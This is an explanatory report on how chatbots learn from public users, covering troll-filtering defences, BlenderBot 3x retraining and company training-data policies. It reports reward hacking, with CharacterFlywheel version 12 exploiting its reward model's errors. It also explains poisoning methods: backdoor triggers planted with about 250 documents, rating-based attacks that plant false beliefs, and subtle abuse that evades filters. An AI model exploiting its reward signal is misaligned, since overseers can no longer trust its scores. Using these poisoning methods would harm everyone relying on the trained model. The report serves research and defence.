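The simplest defence in the study checks each message separately. The software divides the training data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this until it has checked every part. If a user labelled a message safe but the classifier predicts that it is unsafe, the software removes the message or reverses its label. It then trains a new classifier on the revised data.

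This can work even though trolls contributed to the data behind each prediction. If most labels are right, the classifier tends to learn the right pattern, and the trolls' labels stand out as exceptions. The method therefore depends on helpers outweighing trolls on each kind of message.

Removal by user applies the same check to all of a user's labels together. If the share that disagrees with the predictions is above a limit, the software throws out everything that user contributed. The method relies on the tendency of trolls to mislabel repeatedly. One odd label could be an honest mistake, but eight out of ten probably aren't. The drawback is that the software also loses a troll's correct labels, which make up 20% of the total for a troll who mislabels 80% of messages. A third method removes the users whose labels disagree most often, then removes individual messages from everyone else.

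### A trust score

Ju and colleagues also designed a softer method, which considers a user's record without automatically accepting or rejecting everything they sent. It gives each message *x* a score:

score(*x*) = α × *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) × *g*(other messages by the same user)

Here *f* measures how well the user's label fits the classifier's prediction:

*f* = *yp* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*)

In this formula, *y* is the user's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and *p* is the predicted chance that the message is unsafe. *f* is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label. The function *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other messages, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the message itself. The software removes messages that score below a cut-off.

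Suppose α and the cut-off are both 0.5. A troll writes an obvious insult and marks it safe. The classifier gives a 90% chance that it is unsafe, so *f* is 0.1. The troll's other messages average 0.3, so the score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. This is below the cut-off, so the software removes the insult.

A helper, meanwhile, marks a dark joke as safe. The classifier gives the joke a 60% chance of being unsafe, so *f* is 0.4, and a method that looked only at that message would remove it. But the helper's other messages average 0.95, so the joke scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675 and stays in.

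The record can also count against a message that looks fine by itself. If the same troll sends a message with an *f* of 0.6, it scores only 0.45 and is discarded. This helps if the classifier missed a bad message, but it wastes a good one if the label was right.

The paper uses α inconsistently. In the formula above, α = 1 makes the software ignore the user's record, but in a later test on real conversations, α = 0 does this. Meta's technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, describes a version of the score that adds α times the total for the user's other messages. The later test probably used a similar version, so its values of α shouldn't be used in the formula above.

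### How much the defences helped

The classifier's error rate was 4% with only helpers and 31% with ordinary trolls and no defence. The combined method reduced the error rate with trolls to 12%. Even perfect removal of the trolls' bad labels left it at 8%, because the classifier had less data to learn from, so the combined method prevented most of the avoidable errors.

| Users | No defence | Removal by message | Removal by user | Both | Trust score | Perfect removal |
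|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Half trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Half master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

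Ju and colleagues concluded that methods which consider the user work best. Their results support this for the combined method and, in most cases, for the trust score. But removal by user alone did no better than removal by message against any type of troll, and usually did worse. A user's record seems to help mainly when the software also checks individual messages.

The combined method also removed many good examples. Against ordinary trolls, it caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. Losing the good examples did little harm in this test, since the error rate with only helpers rose by one percentage point. It might matter more to a developer with very little data on some subject.

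Removing people has another drawback, which SafetyMix could not measure because each of its messages has a correct label. People often disagree about what is harmful, so someone whose labels look wrong may simply have different views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of human ratings that developers use for training. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These raters were not necessarily trolls, and their inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so removing them changed which answers counted as harmful as well as reducing noise.

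### The trolls who got through

No method reduced the harm from gaslight trolls, who write only subtle abuse and mark all of it safe. With no defence, they raised the error rate to 21%, less than ordinary trolls did. The methods that consider the user made it worse, with error rates of 28% to 38%. The best defence, soft bootstrapping, left the error rate at 21%. It trains the classifier on a mixture of users' labels and the classifier's own predictions, without removing anything.

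The reason is probably how the software identifies suspicious labels. In this experiment, helpers wrote only ordinary messages. All the subtle abuse came from trolls, so nobody had labelled any of it correctly. A classifier trained on this data would tend to predict that subtle abuse was safe, which would match the trolls' labels. Its predictions might even conflict with helpers' labels, if the helpers' plain insults resembled the trolls' messages closely enough. Removal by message caught only 12% of the bad examples, and 71% of what it removed was fine.

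Ju and colleagues tentatively gave a similar explanation, but it is hard to square with one of their results. Removal by user caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages without removing any good ones, yet it had the highest error rate, 38%. Removing only bad data should not make a classifier worse. The mismatch may arise because the detection figures describe the best-performing models, while the error rates are averages.

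These error rates show that learning to accept subtle abuse made the classifier worse at recognising plain abuse. They don't measure how well it recognised subtle abuse, because the test messages were all ordinary ones.

SafetyMix's simulated trolls don't adapt to the defence. Trolls who did adapt might also beat the methods that worked here, for example by using a second account to behave well or by being polite for a week before starting. A method that relies on a user's record can do little about someone who sends one message from each of a hundred accounts.

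### A check on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tried the trust score on 527 messages people sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the software had to find the bad ones.

The users who wrote these messages did not label them. A system that learned by imitating its users would treat every message as acceptable, so an abusive message would have the same effect as one that a gaslight troll had marked safe. Even so, the trust score this time found bad messages more accurately than judging each message separately did, for several values of α.

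In SafetyMix, the software learned to recognise bad labels from data that included the trolls' contributions. For the real conversations, Ju and colleagues instead used a safety classifier that other researchers had already trained on other data, so BlenderBot 3's users could not teach it to overlook their abuse. This suggests that a filter should learn from people other than those it checks, although the study did not test the two kinds of classifier against each other.

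The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because bad messages did not necessarily come from trolls. In a sample of the website's conversations, crowdworkers considered only 42% of people's bad messages rude or inappropriate. The test also did not involve training a chatbot on the filtered messages. Meta still went on to filter the training data for BlenderBot 3x by user.

### Were Tay's attackers like these trolls?

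The people who attacked Tay were mostly blunt. They told it to repeat slurs and praise for Hitler, and CNNMoney reported that others tricked it into agreeing with hateful speech. Their messages were more like the ordinary abuse in SafetyMix than the gaslight trolls' carefully worded messages, and an independent safety classifier would probably have caught much of the abuse.

The people who trolled Tay did resemble gaslight trolls in another way, though. As far as we know, Tay didn't ask users to label anything. If it learned from their language at all, every message it stored counted as worth saying, as if the user had marked it safe. Some users who got Tay to agree with them may have written nothing offensive themselves. A message like "do you agree?" would pass any safety check, though it would teach a bot very little.

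A filter on Tay's training data could not have stopped the tweets that users dictated, because the echo command worked whether or not Tay learned anything. The filter might have kept the dictated text from appearing later in replies to other people, if Tay did save it.

Timing would also have been a problem. Most of the methods that Ju and colleagues tested need a collection of messages to divide up and compare, so they suit batch retraining. Software with a classifier ready could calculate a trust score as messages arrive, but it would have no history for a user's first few messages. Many of Tay's attackers had probably never written to it before the afternoon of the attack.

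### How little poison it takes

SafetyMix describes trolls as a share of users, but later experiments with large language models have cast serious doubt on many people's assumption that the effect of bad contributions depends on their share of the training data. If that assumption were right, training on a hundred times as much data would reduce the effect of a few bad contributions to a hundredth.

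In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained the larger models on more text, as developers normally do, but added the same numbers of poisoned documents at each size. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Here, the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behave normally.

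The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the share that the NIST presentation had suggested in the same year. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave and might use people's conversations. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how well the attack worked.

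Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training companies do before a release, and more training on clean data gradually weakened one of them. A backdoor also differs from what people think happened to Tay, whose replies were offensive without any secret phrase. But the finding undermines the idea that enough helpful users will outweigh the trolls.

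Those attackers could write anything into the training data. A chatbot user normally has less control and can only prompt the chatbot and rate its replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that this can be enough for a single user to change a model for everyone. Their simulated attacker prompted a small open model in ways that sometimes produced false statements, and gave those replies a thumbs-up. The researchers then trained the model on a mix of these ratings and ordinary ones.

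In one experiment, an attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 rated examples to convince the model that an invented animal was real. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. As Souly and colleagues also found, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. With only 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

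The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model mostly answered as it had before the attack, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, only 16% of its answers about the invented animal were false. The attack worked better on computer code, where 60% of the programs the model wrote after 200 bad ratings contained an insecure setting that the attacker had favoured. Hillel and colleagues suggested that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it something new.

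They tested small open models, and noted that commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. They also didn't try filtering by user. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute might help, because one person giving hundreds of ratings on the same obscure subject stands out. A safety classifier like the one Ju and colleagues used would not help, because a sentence about an animal that likes apples contains nothing unsafe. In this respect, the attacker is much like a gaslight troll.

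### When clean data makes it worse

Testing suspicious data separately may not reveal whether it is safe to use. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data has little effect until a developer mixes it with clean data. A model trained only on the suspicious examples can therefore behave normally even when adding them to the rest of the data would be unsafe.

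In the main experiment, the researchers told a small model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from a copy of itself through unrelated text, but this new copy never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training with an additional 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for users with other names or none. This time, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

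Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear what German goes with. It could be the name or the task of continuing numbers, and training tends to settle on the task, which takes up most of the text. The ordinary lists involve the same task without German, so only the name is left. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name:

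*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the result to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, *q* is 0 and the result stays at about 3%.

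The formula fits the main results well, but it doesn't explain why one model learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. Clean data also doesn't always strengthen poison. In an earlier study that Clarke and colleagues cite, replacing a quarter of the data with harmless examples nearly stopped a trait from spreading.

They also got the effect with bad behaviour, although it was smaller. They trained a model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing score. When the model was given that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise unacceptable, not much more than before training. Adding clean examples raised this to 15.7%. All the language models were small, and the researchers constructed the data themselves, so it is unclear how often this would happen with ordinary users' messages.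 The effect is still a problem for any filter that approves messages one at a time, because whether an example does harm can depend on what else is in the training set.

### Filtering the lessons

Defences have improved less clearly than attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a lack of research on protecting models that learn from a fixed set of ratings against deliberate reversal of those ratings, as opposed to random mistakes. The evidence on how hard such attacks are is mixed. The paper cites a proof that an attacker who adds false ratings may need a great many, but also a method for choosing a small number of existing ratings to reverse.

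Filtering still helps, even if most users are honest. Some of the researchers behind BlenderBot 3 returned to learning from users in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They found places in real ChatGPT conversations where people had complained or asked for changes, and had a small model rewrite the replies to address that feedback. Training on all the rewrites raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original replies by only 2.5 percentage points. Training on only the rewrites that a reward model scored highly raised it by 23.4 points.

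This filter judged the lesson rather than the user who prompted it, though Jin and colleagues also excluded users with little history or no meaningful feedback. It catches bad advice whether or not the user meant harm, but it works only as well as its reward model. Training a reward model on users' own ratings brings back some of the earlier problems. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's researchers reported that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the bot is being flattering, so the team used predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank candidate replies.

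### Users who are too polite

Dividing people into helpers and trolls also leaves out those who mislead a system by being nice to it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's successes, as judged from users' reactions. The models were shopping assistants in a simulated online shop, where the simulated customers sometimes gave up politely. One customer asked for men's loafers under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The customer replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The software judging reactions scored this as a complete success.

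A few such mistakes were enough to ruin a model. Three of five assistants learned from one to three of these polite replies on the first night, then bought almost nothing and never recovered. Ju and colleagues had left open whether errors would build up if a system learned repeatedly from its users, and in Kongsilp's experiments they did. Across 97 two-week runs, the assistants that had learned from a larger share of failures ended with much lower scores.

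Kongsilp then added a step that checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the next five assistants did almost as well as ones that learned from the true results, but then they gradually got worse, apparently because they had too few lessons to learn from. The step didn't help in a customer service test where customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The software read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the cases the assistant learned from, it had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

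## Did training on public conversations improve BlenderBot?

In June 2023 Meta published BlenderBot 3x, a version of BlenderBot 3 that it had retrained on the conversations from its public website. In ordinary conversation, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new version's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. BlenderBot 3x learned from the bot's own past replies, which a reward model had sorted into good and bad with a lot of help from paid workers. When Meta instead trained a smaller model to imitate the people who had talked to the bot, the model got worse.

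### Grading millions of replies

Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages, and many of those ratings were doubtful. In their paper analysing the public conversations, Xu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to label all the messages.

The researchers had 94,428 thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users, and 22,928 crowdworker labels on messages from both people and the bot. They also tried adding existing collections of safe and unsafe text, because unsafe messages were rare compared with other kinds of bad messages. They filtered the ratings using removal by user, one of the methods Meta had tested on simulated trolls.

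| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy on good or bad | Accuracy on safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Xu and colleagues used the last version from then on because it was much better on safety and only slightly less accurate on general quality. All these figures may be somewhat too high, since the good-or-bad test included only messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed.

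Labels from paid crowdworkers were far more useful, one for one, than ratings from users. In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 crowdworker labels was right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on about 80,000 user ratings. Once the researchers had used about 19,000 crowdworker labels, adding all the user ratings raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. However, the test measured agreement with crowdworkers, which favored models trained on crowdworker labels.

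### Learning what not to say

Language models normally learn by imitating text, which works for good replies but offers no obvious way to use bad ones. To train on bad replies, Meta used the Cringe loss, introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from doing what its developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

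A chatbot writes a reply one word (or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. The Cringe loss goes through a bad reply word by word. At each step it picks another word that the model also rates highly and compares the two scores:

loss = log(1 + exp(*s*₋ − *s*₊))

Here *s*₋ is the score of the word in the bad reply and *s*₊ is the score of the alternative. Suppose the bad reply was "You are stupid", and after "You are" the bot gives "stupid" a score of 3 and the alternative, "right", a score of 2. The loss is log(1 + *e*), or about 1.31. Training lowers the score of "stupid" and raises the score of "right". If they reach 1 and 3, the loss is only about 0.13, and further training changes them little.

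The method is crude in some ways. It also penalises harmless words such as "You" and "are", and the alternative is just another word to which the model gives a high probability, which could be worse. Adolphs and colleagues assumed that the model was already good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives and that nobody had mislabelled replies on purpose. They warned that the second assumption would not hold for a public chatbot with trolls.

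The method worked well when the labels were honest. When Adolphs and colleagues gave a small chatbot toxic comments from Wikipedia, 59.4% of its replies were safe before training and 94.5% were safe afterwards. They then had the chatbot write new replies, labeled them with a safety classifier, and trained on those too, which raised the figure to 99.9%. The same classifier scored the final replies, but a separate toxicity checker supported the result.

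### What happened when the bot copied people

Before retraining the full-size bot, Xu and colleagues used a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights to compare several ways of learning from the public conversations. They tested each new version on messages it had not trained on, using the reward model to estimate how good its replies were. They also measured how many words these replies shared with replies that lab members had supplied.

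| What the researchers added to the training | Reward model's score | Overlap with the lab's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Other public dialogue data | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All human messages, to copy | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All bot messages, to copy | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Bot messages with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Bot messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
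| Only the bot messages that the full reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Bot messages that the full reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, after two rounds | 94.5% | 17.8 |

(The paper's text gives 90.4% for the last version, but this seems to be a slip, since it also says that the second round improved the result.)

The 79.0% result is the closest thing to a controlled test of what many people believe happened to Tay. Meta trained a chatbot to imitate everything the public had typed, including the abuse. It trained another copy of the same model on the bot's side of the same conversations, and that copy scored 84.2%. The two versions differed mainly in whose words they imitated. All the versions that used public conversations also used the other dialogue data, so imitating people lowered the score by 3.9 points from the 82.9% it would otherwise have been.

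However, this was batch retraining, and Tay may not have copied its users at all. Most of the bad messages people sent had faults other than being inappropriate, so the model could have scored lower by picking up those faults, without becoming racist or insulting anyone. Xu and colleagues did not publish a safety score for this version.

Trolls may not have been the only problem. People often talk to a chatbot in ways they wouldn't want it to talk to them, for example by giving it orders. On the project's web page, Xu and colleagues share a version of the human messages that excludes anyone who ever triggered the safety classifier. Their comparison doesn't include a model trained on this version, so we don't know whether excluding these users would have helped.

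Copying people had worked in LIGHT, Meta's fantasy game. Shuster and colleagues had assumed that an engaged player would write a good reply even when the bot made a mistake, which was reasonable in a game where both were acting a character. LIGHT's bots were also tested differently. They had to pick out what a player had really said, which favours imitation, whereas the reward model scored the quality of BlenderBot's replies. But players also became more willing to start another conversation as LIGHT's bots improved, so the bots had gained more than skill at imitation.

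### How much the public's ratings helped

Training directly on users' ratings helped only slightly and made the bot's replies less similar to the lab's. Most messages had no rating, so there was little to learn from. When a reward model trained on the same ratings was used to label all the bot's messages, the score rose to 89.5%, within a point of the score with the full reward model. This is the best evidence in the study that the public's feedback was useful. Paid labels made the reward model much more accurate, but in this comparison the bot got most of the benefit without them.

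The bad examples seem to have mattered less than the good ones. Adding the bad examples raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, though it raised the overlap with the lab's replies by more.

These scores may be misleading because the full reward model was used both to choose the training examples and to score the results. If it wrongly favored a certain kind of reply, the bot would learn to produce more of them and get a higher score. Overlap with the lab's replies is a more independent check. It rose from 16.3 to 17.8 in the best version, so the bot probably did improve. But a good reply can share few words with the lab's, so Meta still had to ask people whether they liked the bot's replies.

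### The full-size bot

Xu and colleagues then trained the 175-billion-weight model in three rounds. In each round, the reward model and an updated safety classifier labelled replies as good or bad. The researchers threw out replies labelled good if the user had said something unsafe during the conversation. The reward model missed some bad replies in the first round, so they added handwritten rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also began using labels only when the reward model's confidence was above 80%.

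Crowdworkers judged the replies of each version in 213 public conversations that the reward model had not trained on.

| Version | Good | Inappropriate | Off-topic | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| After one round | 88.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

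The overall gain of nine points is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the crowdworkers judged only one reply per conversation. The fall in inappropriate replies is much less certain, because it could amount to just a handful of replies. The bot also produced more nonsense after the first round, and the amount didn't drop below its starting level until the third. Because the engineers changed the labelling along the way, we can't attribute all of the later improvement to the public conversations.

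Meta also put BlenderBot 3x on the public website and compared it with BlenderBot 3 across 957 conversations in total. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40% and 1.63% respectively. These ratings came from organic users, so they are a useful addition to the crowdworkers' ratings.

The details are less reliable. If each model had half the conversations, and these were about as long as the earlier ones, each sent roughly 5,800 messages. Users would then have given about 200 thumbs-ups to BlenderBot 3x and 120 to its predecessor, a fairly convincing difference. But they would have flagged only about four messages from BlenderBot 3x as inappropriate, and nine from the older bot. They also marked slightly more of BlenderBot 3x's messages as nonsensical, contrary to the crowdworkers' findings.

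### Hostile conversations

The 213 conversations that crowdworkers judged were all ones Meta considered safe, so they show little about how BlenderBot 3x behaved with the people who had caused the most trouble.

Xu and colleagues tested the smaller model in hostile conversations, and at first the results were disappointing. In the most hostile group, where the original safety classifier had flagged at least 5% of the messages, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after training on the replies that the reward model had labelled. The reward model's score rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, so the training would have looked like a clear success by that score alone.

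The safety test's percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 replies per group, so the fall of 4.4 points may be partly due to chance. But the training hadn't made the model safer. Xu and colleagues suggested that the reward model also had to detect many other faults, and that it had labelled some unsafe replies as good.

They then tried several ways of teaching safety separately.

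| What the researchers added | Safe replies, most hostile conversations | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Unsafe replies as bad examples | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| One stock reply to unsafe messages | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Stock replies that mention the topic | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| The same, plus examples of when not to use them | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Penalising unsafe replies often made the model incoherent, probably because the Cringe loss trained it to avoid certain replies without providing suitable alternatives. The researchers then trained it to answer hostile messages with "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" This made it safe but nearly useless, because it gave the same answer in harmless conversations too. Microsoft's Zo previously had a similar problem with religion.

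Naming the topic in the stock reply helped the model connect the reply to particular subjects. The researchers then used the Cringe loss to penalise stock replies in harmless conversations. The resulting model was safe, and the reward model rated its conversation as highly as before. However, the 99.6% figure partly reflects how well the model had learned to change the subject, and again the same software selected the safety examples and scored the results.

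Xu and colleagues had retrained that software, the bot's safety classifier, on the public conversations. Its score for detecting unsafe messages in such conversations, which combines how many it catches with how often its warnings are right, rose from 51.4 to 98.4 out of 100. The old classifier had been running on the website, so the data contained many of the cases it missed. The researchers said that performance on standard safety tests was unaffected, which was true of three of the four they used. On the fourth, a set of messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier, the score fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

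It is unclear how much of this safety training was used for BlenderBot 3x. The description of the full-size training mentions the new classifier but not the stock replies, and the paper gives no separate results for the full-size model in hostile conversations. The claim that BlenderBot 3x is safer "in challenging situations" is therefore based mostly on results from a model with less than a fiftieth as many weights.

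### Learning without paid labels

Other researchers, some of them at Meta, used the same public conversations to see how far a chatbot could improve without paid labels or even thumbs-ups. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on these conversations to predict how people would react to the bot's messages, such as whether they would answer, how much they would write and whether they would sound happy. For each new message, the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot wrote 20 possible replies, and a classifier chose the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

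Some of these signals worked. When the classifier selected replies likely to get an answer of at least 20 words, the share of crowdworkers' judgments favoring the new reply was 12 percentage points higher than the share favoring the original. The lead was 9.5 points when it selected replies likely to get a joyful answer.

Choosing replies simply because people were likely to answer them didn't improve quality. It also raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because people find it hard to ignore an outrageous remark. Choosing replies that were likely to get a joyful answer halved the share to 8.5%. A language model judged which replies were controversial, but it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. Pang and colleagues warned that a bot which avoids controversy might also avoid serious subjects that people want to discuss, such as social injustice.

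Even sincere approval can teach a chatbot bad habits. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Meta AI assistant partly to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight on hearts could also make a model repeatedly sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers limited the damage by also training on the judgements of paid expert annotators, whom Meta still relied on.

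### One batch of conversations

Meta trained BlenderBot 3x in three rounds, but the extra rounds reused conversations it had already collected rather than new ones from further public releases. The model wrote new replies to those conversations, the reward model labelled the replies, and training continued. Xu and colleagues did not report retraining the bot on what people said to BlenderBot 3x, so they didn't test whether a chatbot would keep improving over many releases or whether small errors would build up.

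Meta later tried a much longer cycle with its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. In week-long tests, seven of those eight increased how much people used the characters, which was the researchers' main goal but is not the same as giving better answers.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, which was unusually high, but in only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal testers. People who chatted with version 12 also used it 2.9% less. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and afterwards they treated any figure above 65% as a warning. The small BlenderBot study had no such check, so its steadily rising scores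 are weaker evidence than they seem.

The longer cycle also showed that a reward model goes out of date. A model trained on annotators' judgements up to September 2024 correctly predicted which of two replies they would prefer in October's live chats only 50.3% of the time, about the same as chance. Adding the October judgements raised this to 64.4%. Meta had to keep paying annotators as the characters and their users changed. This problem didn't arise with BlenderBot 3x, which used a single batch of labels.

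## Did these two cases create the rule against live learning?

Companies that run large chatbots don't normally retrain the shared model on a user's messages within minutes or hours of receiving them. They collect conversations, clean them, train a new version and test it before release, much as Meta did with BlenderBot 3x. This is a common practice rather than a law or a published standard, and developers have started to make exceptions. There is little direct evidence that companies retrain in batches because of Tay, though people often trace the practice to it, and almost none that BlenderBot 3 influenced them. Tay did make developers warier of hostile users, and security guides still cite it as a warning. But companies have other reasons to retrain in batches, some much older than either bot.

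### Which conversations companies train on

Most of the largest AI companies train on their users' conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's page about its training data. Microsoft does not use conversations in the new version of its Copilot app to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products.

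| Service | Does the company train on ordinary users' chats? | Chats it leaves out | Cleaning it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Temporary chats; business customers' chats, unless they opt in | Reduces the amount of personal information |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | Deleted chats; business products have separate terms | Separates chats from the user's ID; filters or obscures sensitive data |
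| Gemini (Google) | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Temporary chats | Reviewers assess some replies and suggest better ones |
| Meta AI | Yes | Chats the user has deleted, as of 2024 | May remove duplicates, low-quality material and identifying details |
| Copilot (Microsoft), new app since 18 August 2026 | Not for foundation models | All | None needed |

Anthropic changed its policy most sharply. On 28 August 2025, it asked people with personal accounts whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Existing users had until 8 October to choose, after which they could not keep using Claude without choosing. If users agree, Anthropic stores their chats for five years; otherwise, it stores them for 30 days. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) described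 this as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent, because Anthropic could now use the data unless someone turned the setting off. Users could still turn it off in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Meta gives people less choice. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, though anyone could delete their conversations with Meta AI to keep them out of future training. Meta's current page on its training data doesn't mention an opt-out.

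Microsoft, which released Tay, now has the strictest rule of the five, but its other recent policies give reason to doubt that Tay is why. The older Copilot app, which Microsoft began replacing in August 2026, trained on conversations unless users opted out, according to Microsoft's privacy FAQ. On 24 April 2026, GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, started training on what individual users of its coding assistant type and accept, unless they opt out. Microsoft gives no reason for the new Copilot rule. The new app works inside Word, Excel and Outlook, and Microsoft had already excluded conversations in those programs from training, so it may simply have extended that rule to everyone.

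A user who opts out can still contribute to training by rating a reply. If a ChatGPT user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google may use up to the previous 24 hours of a person's Gemini chats along with their feedback. Ratings are thus among the easiest data for these companies to use, and the simulated attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* exploited them.

### Separate training runs

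The companies publish little about when they train. The clearest evidence that they train in separate batches is Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. When a user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the chats remain in runs already started and models already trained. A company that updated its model with every message would have no reason to make this distinction.

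Meta says it adds data "on a rolling, ongoing basis". This refers to collecting data, which a company can do every day while training on it only occasionally, so it does not imply live learning. Meta improved its chatbot characters on Instagram and its other apps through a series of numbered versions, each trained and tested separately.

It is harder to tell how carefully anyone checks these batches for trolls. Most of the cleaning the companies describe protects privacy. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filters that remove hate speech and spam from public internet pages, not from users' chats. Google's reviewers could notice somebody trying to teach Gemini a slur, but they see only a subset of conversations. None of these accounts mentions a trust score or a limit on how much one person can contribute. Companies may use such defences without publishing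 them, since the details would help attackers.

### What developers took from Tay

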